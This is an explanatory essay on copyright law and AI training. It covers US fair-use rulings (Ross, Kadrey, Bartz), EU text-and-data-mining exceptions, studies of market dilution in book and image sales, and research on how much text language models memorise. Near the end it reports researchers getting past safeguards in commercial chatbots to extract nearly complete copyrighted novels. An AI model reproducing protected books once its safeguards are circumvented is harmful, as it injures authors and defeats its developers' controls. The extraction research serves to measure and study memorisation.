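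For programmers and illustrators, *UpCodes* shows that the Third Circuit has not become hostile to copying in general. An AI developer would have an argument for fair use if it could show that it needed particular works for a purpose their owners did not serve. Few developers can show this for any single novel, so they argue that they need books as a whole, because a model needs a very large amount of good prose and no free collection offers enough. Judge Alsup accepted a version of that argument, but the Third Circuit did not have to consider it for Ross's search engine.

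### How far Ross reaches generative AI

Both courts that ruled against Ross avoided ruling on chatbots. Bibas wrote that "only non-generative AI is before me today". Montgomery-Reeves described Ross's program as one that "would not create any new expression" and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Thomson Reuters itself had told the appeals court that its case differed from other disputes over AI training (Hughes, 2025, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*).

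Other companies behaved as if much more was at stake. The docket in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists briefs for Thomson Reuters from Disney and four other film studios, the record industry and the book publishers, and briefs for Ross from library groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and technology trade associations. Copyright lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

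Rightsholders see the decision as a warning to the makers of chatbots and image generators. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, states this view in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The reasoning is that if a court focuses on the product rather than the training, a company that trains on illustrations to sell illustrations has the same problem as Ross. Its problem may be worse, since Ross's output was public property and an image generator's output competes with the pictures it was trained on.

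Developers can answer that the difference in output helps them. Ross's program did one job, the same one as Westlaw, while a general model does thousands, most of them unrelated to any particular book in its training data. The model also produces new expression, which copyright exists to encourage, whereas Ross added nothing to the opinions it retrieved. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance thinks the Third Circuit did "a disservice to fair use" even in Ross's case.

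The rightsholders' reading looks stronger for specialised products than for general ones. A tool that a company trains on stock photographs and markets to buyers of stock photographs closely resembles Ross, while a chatbot that helps a pharmacist draft a letter does not, even if its training data included a novel. This distinction is bad for the novelist, whose book probably went into a general model, and somewhat better for the illustrator. The programmer is in between, because developers do market coding assistants to people who would otherwise write or commission code, but copyright protects functional work less strongly, and the programmer has usually licensed the code to the public on conditions.

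Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to a US Department of Justice statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support a fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The department's views do not bind judges, and Ross lost despite citing the statement.

The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York directly raise the question of generative AI. In April 2025 a panel of federal judges combined cases by *The New York Times*, other news publishers and book authors before Judge Stein in Manhattan for pretrial proceedings. Virginia Lawyers Weekly singled out the *Times* suit as one where Bibas's caveat could limit the force of his ruling. New York is in the Second Circuit, so Stein must follow that court's decision on Google's book search but not Third Circuit rulings. OpenAI can cite the Google decision to defend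 copying entire works, and the publishers can cite it for the importance of showing readers only snippets.

The *Times* also has evidence that the *Bartz* plaintiffs lacked, because its complaint includes examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI maintains that training is fair use, that such copying is a rare fault it is working to remove, and that the newspaper had to manipulate the system to get those results. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, which bear on the factual question of how often ordinary users see such copies. If copies appear regularly in those records, OpenAI cannot rely on Alsup's reasoning as he stated it. If they hardly ever appear, the publishers will need to base their argument, as Thomson Reuters did, on the purpose of the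 product and the customers it takes from them.

### The European exception for text and data mining

European judges apply a list of specific exceptions rather than an open-ended defence like fair use. The relevant exceptions are in the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data in digital form "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. It provides two exceptions for copying works for this purpose, which cover different users and set different conditions.

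Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, when they mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access, but the owner cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids the mining has no effect. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that train models for profit. They too need lawful access, and they may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. Anthropic would have had trouble meeting either condition, because it kept a permanent library of books from LibGen.

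Owners can also opt out of Article 4 by expressly reserving the right to mine their work "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the public internet means in a machine-readable form. The directive's preamble mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions, and owners commonly use robots.txt. Under Stein's ruling, a crawler that ignores robots.txt does not break an access control, but in Europe the file may remove the developer's defence to infringement. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

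An opt-out is more useful to a newspaper than to a freelance illustrator. The newspaper controls its website, so it can use robots.txt to block developers' crawlers and offer those developers a licence. The illustrator's drawing may also be on a client's page, a bookseller's listing and a fan's blog, which she cannot edit. A copyright owner who does not opt out has in effect agreed to unpaid mining, because Article 4 provides no compensation.

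German courts have tested what counts as an opt-out. The photographer Robert Kneschke found that LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website while compiling its dataset. The site's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade downloading content with automated programs. LAION had downloaded the picture so that software could check whether it matched its caption, and it released the resulting dataset for free.

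In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under Germany's version of the research exception. The judges held that building a dataset can count as research when its purpose is to make later discoveries possible, and that LAION kept the exception even though companies also used what it published. They did not need to rule on the opt-out, but they suggested that one written in plain English might be machine-readable now that software can understand it. This suggestion has some merit, because a company that sells software able to read contracts would struggle to argue that its crawler cannot read a website's terms.

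In December 2025 the appeal court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal and held that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the one for research. The judges were not satisfied that software available in 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph, could have understood and acted on the agency's terms. On that approach, the same terms might work as an opt-out for a download today. But copyright owners who relied on written terms in the years when developers assembled many of their datasets may not have reserved their rights.

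Kneschke's case was about assembling a dataset, which leaves open whether the exception also covers training a generative model on one. The definition of mining seems wide enough, because training extracts patterns and correlations, and the AI Act's drafters plainly assumed that the mining rules apply to general-purpose models. Opponents reply that legislators in 2019 had analysis in mind and never debated systems that generate text and images. They also cite the general EU rule that an exception may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court refused to extend the exception to song lyrics that a model had memorised.

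In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher sued after a user asked Google's chatbot to summarise one of the publisher's articles. The publisher said the answer gave away much of the article. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether training such a chatbot reproduces the works it learns from and, if so, whether Article 4 excuses the copying. It also asked whether an answer containing parts of an article communicates those parts to the public, and whether Google is responsible when a user's request prompts the copying.

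The Court's interpretation of the directive binds national courts throughout the Union. If Article 4 covers generative training, European owners can demand payment only for works they have reserved in time and in the right form. If it does not, developers who train in Europe would need permission or another exception for everything they copy, and would have a strong reason to train elsewhere.

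## How courts weigh harm to the market for human work

A developer can show that training was transformative and still lose on fair use, because judges must also consider how the copying affects the market for the original work. In 1985, the Supreme Court called this fourth factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use." If a writer has lost readers to AI, the lost sales may therefore help decide whether the developer broke the law, not only how much it pays.

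### Three ways a romance novelist could lose money

Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year, and a developer trains a chatbot on all her novels without asking.

If users can get a chatbot to print a novelist's latest book, or something close enough to infringe, they don't need to buy a copy. Both sides in these suits accept that such lost sales count as market harm.

She might also lose a licence fee, even though her readers buy as many books as before. The developer could have paid her for permission to train on the novels, but it used them without paying.

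Other people might also use the chatbot to write their own romances. Their books share her small-town settings and her feuding neighbours who fall in love, but repeat none of her sentences or detailed plots. Copyright does not protect those settings or that basic storyline. Some readers buy these books instead of hers, others no longer notice hers among so many, and her sales fall to 7,000. This is market dilution, the closest of these harms to what displaced authors complain about.

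The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report divided the fourth factor in the same way, into lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing. Judge Chhabria used the same division the following month in *Kadrey v. Meta* and found only the dilution argument promising.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on 25 June. But Judge Chhabria began his opinion by warning developers that he expected training on protected works without permission to be illegal in most cases.

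He agreed with Alsup that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, whereas several plaintiffs had used chatbots to find recipes, get tax advice or translate documents. Because the first factor favoured Meta so strongly, the plaintiffs needed to win "decisively" on market harm.

The writers suing Meta could not show that Llama replaced their books. Meta had adjusted its models to stop them repeating training text, and even with prompts designed to extract that text, neither side's expert could get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The Second Circuit had allowed Google's search tool to show scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16 per cent of a book. Judge Chhabria also rejected the plaintiffs' main theory, that Meta had deprived them of licence fees.

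He called dilution the "potentially winning" argument. He thought it would often defeat fair use because no earlier technology had allowed one person to produce so many competing works with so little effort. But he did not expect it to affect all authors equally. Readers who want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson will still buy it, but lesser-known ones may lose sales. To him, typical romances, spy novels, gardening guides and news articles also seemed vulnerable. He wrote that AI books would probably not hurt Agatha Christie but could prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from selling enough to keep writing.

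The thirteen authors had barely made this argument. They did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. When Meta offered expert testimony that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales, they replied with a few paragraphs from an expert who cited press reports of AI books on Amazon. Chhabria listed what this left unanswered:

1. whether Llama could write such books, now or in the near future;
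2. whether the AI books on sale competed with these plaintiffs' books, such as Silverman's memoir;
3. how many sales they took, and whether the loss would grow;
4. how much smaller the threat would be if developers could not copy books.

Meta had to prove fair use, but once it produced evidence of no harm, the authors needed some evidence of harm. Chhabria wrote that any real evidence of dilution would have sent the question to a jury. He admitted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality".

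The ruling binds only those thirteen authors, since the case was not yet a class action. The judge's remarks about dilution do not bind other judges, and he did not need them to rule for Meta. In June 2026 the authors, who also include Ta-Nehisi Coates and Laura Lippman, asked him to let them appeal, as MediaPost reported in *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They needed his permission because a party normally cannot appeal until a case ends, and their claim over Meta's uploading was still pending. They argued that other judges had already reached different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

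### Whether a lost licence fee counts

Most of the authors' argument about harm concerned licence fees, and the two sides argued at length about whether a market for training licences existed. Chhabria thought it did not matter whether one did. A novelist loses a fee only if the developer needed her permission, which it did only if the copying was not fair use. If she uses the lost fee to prove that the copying was unfair, she assumes what she set out to prove. Any owner could make the same argument in any fair use case, even against a parodist, because an unlicensed user has by definition not paid for a licence.

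One solution is to count lost licence fees only where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop. The Second Circuit took this approach in the Texaco case and counted the fees, because companies could already pay for permission to photocopy journal articles. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before the company turned to pirate libraries, which is evidence of such a market for books. But a developer may buy a licence merely to avoid a lawsuit, so a deal does not prove that the developer needed one.

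Chhabria excluded only licence fees for a transformative use, which explains why Judge Bibas could count the potential market for training data against Ross Intelligence, whose use he had found not to be transformative. On this approach the lost fee rarely decides a case, because it counts only when the use is not transformative, and the developer's fair use defence is then already weak. The objection that counting these fees is circular seems right for a general chatbot, where the claim of market harm rests mainly on them. It is weaker for a product that does the same job as the works it copied.

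### The argument for counting dilution

Chhabria's argument for dilution avoids this circle because it starts with readers who buy a different book. It has five premises:

1. A sale lost to a similar book is still a lost sale, even if the similar book copies nothing. Chhabria called this "indirect substitution".
2. A model lets people produce such books in enormous numbers, in a tiny fraction of the time an author needs.
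3. The model writes them better because its developer trained it on copyrighted books.
4. If developers could freely train in this way, the authors of those books would lose a substantial part of their market.
5. Authors who expect to earn less have less reason to write, and copyright exists to preserve that reason.

If all five hold, the copying harms the market for the books the developer copied, and a transformative purpose may not be enough to excuse the copying. Chhabria explained that the issue had not mattered before because one similar novel hardly affects another's sales, and because earlier tools such as Google's book search could at most show readers the originals.

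Two days earlier, Judge Alsup had rejected the same theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared training a model to "training schoolchildren to write well", which could also produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright law is not concerned with that kind of displacement. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because teaching children does not create a product that lets one person generate countless books.

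The scale of the harm alone doesn't answer Alsup's argument, because if copyright law excludes a kind of harm, it excludes any amount of it. Chhabria has a better reply in the wording of the fourth fair use factor, which covers the effect of the use on the potential market and makes no exception for harm from works that don't infringe. The Supreme Court has excluded some harm, such as sales lost because a parody made the original look ridiculous. But a chatbot's romance replaces a novel for the reader who buys it, which a parody that puts readers off the original does not do.

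The Copyright Office had accepted dilution before either judge ruled. Its staff admitted they were in "uncharted territory" but thought the statute's wording and purpose supported them, in a passage quoted in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Their example was that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would reduce human romance writers' sales and make their books harder to find. They also thought imitation of an author's style could harm her market. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, points out that neither idea appears in controlling case law or in the text of the Copyright Act.

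The Copyright Office issued the report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version", less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* (2025). Judges may find the report's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Whether lawful competition can count as harm

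Meta argued that judges should ignore competition from books that don't infringe, because such competition is legitimate. This objection is the most serious legal difficulty for the theory. Copyright leaves genres, styles and plot outlines free for later authors to use. If judges count sales lost to new books that use these elements as harm, earlier authors may gain some of the control that the law withholds.

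The same dispute is now part of the litigation against OpenAI in New York. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that outside groups have filed 56 briefs there, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* romances and could not stop readers from buying AI-assisted romances instead. Trade and policy groups make similar points, including the technology industry association CCIA in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) and the R Street Institute, a think tank, in *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026).

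The *Bridgerton* example is correct about the new romances, but Quinn would be suing a developer, not the people who wrote them, for copying her own books. The developer would ask a judge to excuse that copying, and the effect on her sales is relevant to whether the judge should.

Meta also relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, because Accolade later sold games that competed with Sega's. Chhabria answered that Accolade had wanted only the functional parts of the code, and its games gained nothing from Sega's creative expression. A language model, by contrast, learns from how an author expresses her ideas through her choice and order of words. That distinction is persuasive, but the model's output may still share only unprotected features with her books.

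Authors Alliance also warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Chhabria's emphasis on scale would protect a human author who copies a shelf of romances to study them, but perhaps not the maker of a future writing tool. The theory seems defensible if judges confine it to sales the developer took *because* it copied protected expression. If a chatbot could have written equally popular romances without training on any copyrighted novels, the novelist lost those sales to ordinary competition.

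### What readers prefer

In a 2025 experiment, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether AI prose can replace an author's. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave three chatbots the same instructions and sample passages. They then fine-tuned one of the chatbots, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 living authors, producing a separate model for each author.

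The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers tended to choose the AI passage, and a ratio below 1 means they tended to choose the human passage.

| Readers | Ordinary chatbot, style | Ordinary chatbot, quality | Fine-tuned model, style | Fine-tuned model, quality |
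|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Trained writers strongly preferred the human passages until the model was fine-tuned on the author's books, after which they preferred the model's. On quality, the estimated chance that they would choose the fine-tuned model's passage was 58 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for general readers. Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the work of turning raw text into a publishable book. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers after fine-tuning.

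These results challenge Chhabria's guess that a distinctive voice protects a famous author. But the human passages were imitations too, so the experiment does not show that readers would prefer an AI imitation of Han Kang to her own writing. A 450-word passage also does not test plotting, and buyers who know a machine wrote a book may avoid it. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well out of date, so the results for ordinary prompting probably understate what current models can do.

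### What happened to sales

Two of the same researchers then studied actual sales with Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, and another colleague. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 14,419 self-published genre novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through an AI-writing detector and matched the novel to daily sales data from one of the five largest publishers. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of it.

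Such books made up 20 per cent of the sample but 12.1 per cent of sales in the period around their release. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful sold 80,431 copies and earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

In the study, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty, and revenue per title would tend to fall even without AI as the older titles age and sell less. A better test compares what books earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. On that measure, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. It fell in seven of eight among books with no detected AI text, so the decline does not come only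 from poorly selling AI books lowering the average.

The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where revenue per human-written book rose 35 per cent. AI had reached this group latest and least. Across genres and months, human-written books held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest and about 63 per cent where they were most common. Both findings are consistent with dilution, but genres differ in other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

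Another study is more reassuring about established authors. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that books with AI content made up more than half of 2025 releases but attracted fewer readers than other books. Authors who were publishing before language models spread released more books than before, and their output of books without AI held steady. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*.

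Reimers and Waldfogel judged a book's use mainly by how many people had rated it. The January 2026 version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, described a sample of over 333,000 e-books and a second set of 479,000 that let them follow authors' careers. A later abstract concluded that AI had not displaced authors active before language models. That finding does not show whether those authors' incomes held up, because an author can publish as many novels as before and earn less from each.

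The same research suggests some benefit to readers. The January version estimated that AI could eventually raise the value readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. The later abstract put the gain in 2025 at seven per cent, and the current one describes it as modest. Judges can weigh public benefit under the fourth factor, particularly the creation of new expression, so developers may cite these figures too.

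The evidence of displacement is more direct for illustrators. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes over time in a part of a large online image marketplace that AI had affected with changes in a part it had not. They found that AI images replaced other images and crowded out their production, while quality and variety increased. This design supports a causal claim about AI better than the comparison of book genres does, but it does not isolate the effect of training on copyrighted pictures.

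### Tracing the lost sales to the copying

Authors who sue now can say much more about lost sales than the Kadrey plaintiffs did, because they can show that AI books compete in the same genres as human ones and reach the top of the rankings. They may also have evidence that a developer expected this competition. According to Kang, entertainment unions told the court in the OpenAI case that an early employee had predicted genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved.

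Connecting those sales to a particular defendant is harder. The Amazon study detects AI text but does not identify the model that wrote it, so a novelist suing Meta would still need evidence about Llama. The fourth factor allows judges to consider what would happen if every developer behaved as Meta did, and she can argue that they should, but Chhabria still wanted to know what Llama itself could do.

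She must also separate the effect of the copying from the effect of AI in general. Chhabria wrote that the proper comparison is with a world in which language models exist but have not trained on copyrighted books. In the earlier example, the novelist's sales fell from 10,000 to 7,000. If models trained only on out-of-copyright books would have reduced her sales to 8,000 anyway, the copying accounts for 1,000 of the 3,000 lost sales.

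Meta's own evidence helps her here. Its witnesses praised books as training data, and Chhabria found plenty of evidence that books improve a model's creativity and its handling of long texts. The experiment helps too, because fine-tuning a model on one author's books changed which passages readers preferred. But GPT-4o had already been trained on a vast amount of other text, so its ordinary version does not show what a model trained without copyrighted books could do.

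Chakrabarty and colleagues also searched the Amazon novels for phrases of at least five words that occur in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Such phrases covered 45.0 per cent of the text in the 50 best-selling novels with substantial AI text and 37.7 per cent in the 50 best-selling novels with none. This suggests that successful AI novels reuse more language from existing books. It does not show that any passage came from a particular novel, and the high figure for human bestsellers suggests that genre writers share a good deal of language anyway.

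The illustrator may find the comparison even harder, because a developer could cite CommonCanvas, the Cornell model trained only on openly licensed pictures, to argue that she would have lost her commissions even if nobody had copied her drawings. As such models improve, she can attribute a smaller share of her losses to copying.

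## How much of their training works models can reproduce

The dilution argument works even if a model never repeats a line of the novelist's book. If the model does repeat her lines, her claim is simpler and the developer's defence is weaker. Alsup excused Anthropic's training partly because nobody alleged that Claude's users had received copies. A model can output a recognisable copy of a text, which is called regurgitation, only if it has memorised that text.

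Much of the evidence comes from research groups that include the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor Mark Lemley. Lemley has represented the defendants in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but several of the groups' findings help authors.

### Why some passages stay in the weights

Most training texts leave only general patterns in a model's weights, such as grammar, facts and the conventions of a genre. For some passages, though, the probability of each correct next word is so high that the model has practically one way to continue. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, a large Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Given the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", it continues with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. Researchers can't locate that passage in the weights as they would a file on a disk,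 so they infer that it is there from what the model produces.

Models are more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in their training data, because each copy pushes the weights towards the same words. They memorise famous books largely because people quote them all over the internet. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that large models from four companies had memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote.

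Larger models generally memorise more. A larger training dataset can also increase memorisation, according to *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). But researchers do not fully understand why models of similar size from different companies memorised very different shares of the same book, or why newer Llama models usually memorised more than older ones of about the same size.

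### Calculating the chance of a copy

To find the chance that a model will reproduce a passage exactly, researchers give it the preceding text and multiply the probabilities of the passage's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a passage of 50 tokens, or about 37 English words:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change p, the chance that a model reproduces a passage exactly. For a 50-token passage, if each token has a probability of 0.98, p is about 0.36, so the model will produce the exact passage roughly once in three tries. If each token has a probability of 0.90, p is only about 0.005.

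A user can of course try again. The chance of getting at least one copy in n independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the first case, two tries give about a 60 per cent chance of reproducing the passage. In the second, it takes about 134 tries to reach an even chance. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced this measure of the risk in place of a single pass-or-fail test. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, researchers can calculate p, the chance of reproducing the passage in one try, from the token probabilities without generating the passage.

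Researchers usually test 50 tokens because shorter matches can be coincidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on Wikipedia passages it had trained on and on later passages it could not have seen. The model correctly completed the next ten tokens of about 7.5 per cent of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8 per cent of the later ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been the model predicting ordinary English. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

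Counting only exact matches can miss infringing copies, because a copy with a few words changed can still infringe. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing small differences raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from the same model from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

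### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 study covered 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models. Cooper and colleagues gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, repeating the test every ten characters through the whole book. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the Llama models were trained, and found that only copyright notices and popular quotations were extractable.

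The results varied widely between books. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Each figure is the percentage of the book's text in passages at or above the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
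| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had also memorised about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages chosen at random from Books3. That average seems to support developers who call memorisation a rare fault, but it hides how much the model had memorised of particular books.

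Low figures can underestimate how much of a book a model can reproduce. With 50 tokens of preceding text, the test found about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B, but with 800 tokens it found nearly 80 per cent. In the most extreme case, the researchers gave the same model the first few words of the Harry Potter novel and it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

Even heavily memorised text may never reach a user. In the 2026 work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues set a lower threshold for memorisation by comparing each book with a later one by the same author, which the model could not have seen. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3 per cent of the book was in passages that 100,000 tries would almost certainly reproduce word for word. A passage can count as memorised even if the model has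 only a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing it on each try. At a thousand tries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of seeing such a passage.

The same comparison found that the model had memorised 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff against Meta. This is compatible with Chhabria's finding that no expert could get more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book, because the researchers tested about 37 words at a time, supplied the preceding words from the book, and used the model without the adjustments Meta makes for chat.

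These results are a problem for the lesser-known authors whom Chhabria thought most exposed to dilution, because models tend to memorise famous books. A romance novelist with 10,000 readers probably could not show the extensive copying inside Llama that J.K. Rowling could.

### Books in commercial chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders have to test what the systems will output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Newer models have since overtaken all four systems.

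Researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent through Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent through Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent through GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. They had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. Recovering the text cost about $120 with Claude and less than $10 with each of the others.

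Claude also produced almost all of a second book still in copyright. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, even though the team had mainly chosen titles that Llama was known to have memorised. The team reported its best run for each book and used different settings for each system, so the figures are not averages and cannot be used to rank the systems. They do show that a developer cannot assume its safeguards will prevent a model from reproducing a whole novel.

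Customers can also fine-tune some commercial models, and the 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that this could make them reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, says that plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs have asked about citing that figure. Cooper argues that it is invalid because it counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the excerpts, so they could have supplied many of the matching words. GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent for *The Handmaid's Tale* on the same measure, in a control experiment that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* described as showing almost no extraction.

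Cooper accepts that the paper's long unbroken matches are real, including one of about 460 words. He also thinks fine-tuning could well reveal far more memorised text. A careful plaintiff would cite the long matches and leave out the percentage.

Fine-tuning can also make a model memorise the text it is fine-tuned on. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model went from almost no literal copying to near-perfect reproduction of the public-domain passages used to fine-tune it. A company that fine-tunes a model on a living author's books to imitate her style could therefore end up selling her text.

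### What ordinary users receive

Few people use a chatbot to recover a novel, but answers to ordinary requests can also match text already online. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave that year's chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a short story, and searched a large copy of the web for matching text. On average, 8 to 15 per cent of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that already appeared online. The results were similar for logs of real conversations.

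Fifty characters is eight or nine words, so many of these matches were stock phrases. About 2.5 per cent of responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. People given the same kinds of task copied less, except in film reviews, where some had plagiarised. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, which suggests everyday use poses a greater risk to writers of guides and reference works than to novelists.

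Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, could check outputs against complete training datasets because they used three fully open models. They counted outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens:

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to its training material | 1.4–2.8% |
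| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The last row shows that models can copy without anyone trying to make them do so, although hardly anyone uses a chatbot without asking it something. These models also lacked the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training could raise or lower the rates.

### Code, lyrics and images

Much of what the open models produced unprompted was code and licence notices. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 such outputs from OLMo 3, the model with the 41.4 per cent rate, and found that 72 were coding exercises or other code. About half of the outputs from another model, Comma, were licences and code.

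This gives our programmer limited help. Programmers paste the same licence notices and standard routines into thousands of projects, so a model has many chances to memorise them. Reproducing that shared text does not show that a model would reproduce a function that only he wrote, and the researchers did not test coding assistants.

Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, which probably makes popular ones easy for models to memorise. Ahmed and colleagues note that simple prompts were enough to reproduce lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich case. This is strong evidence about the songs in the case, but it doesn't show how often models can reproduce lyrics in general.

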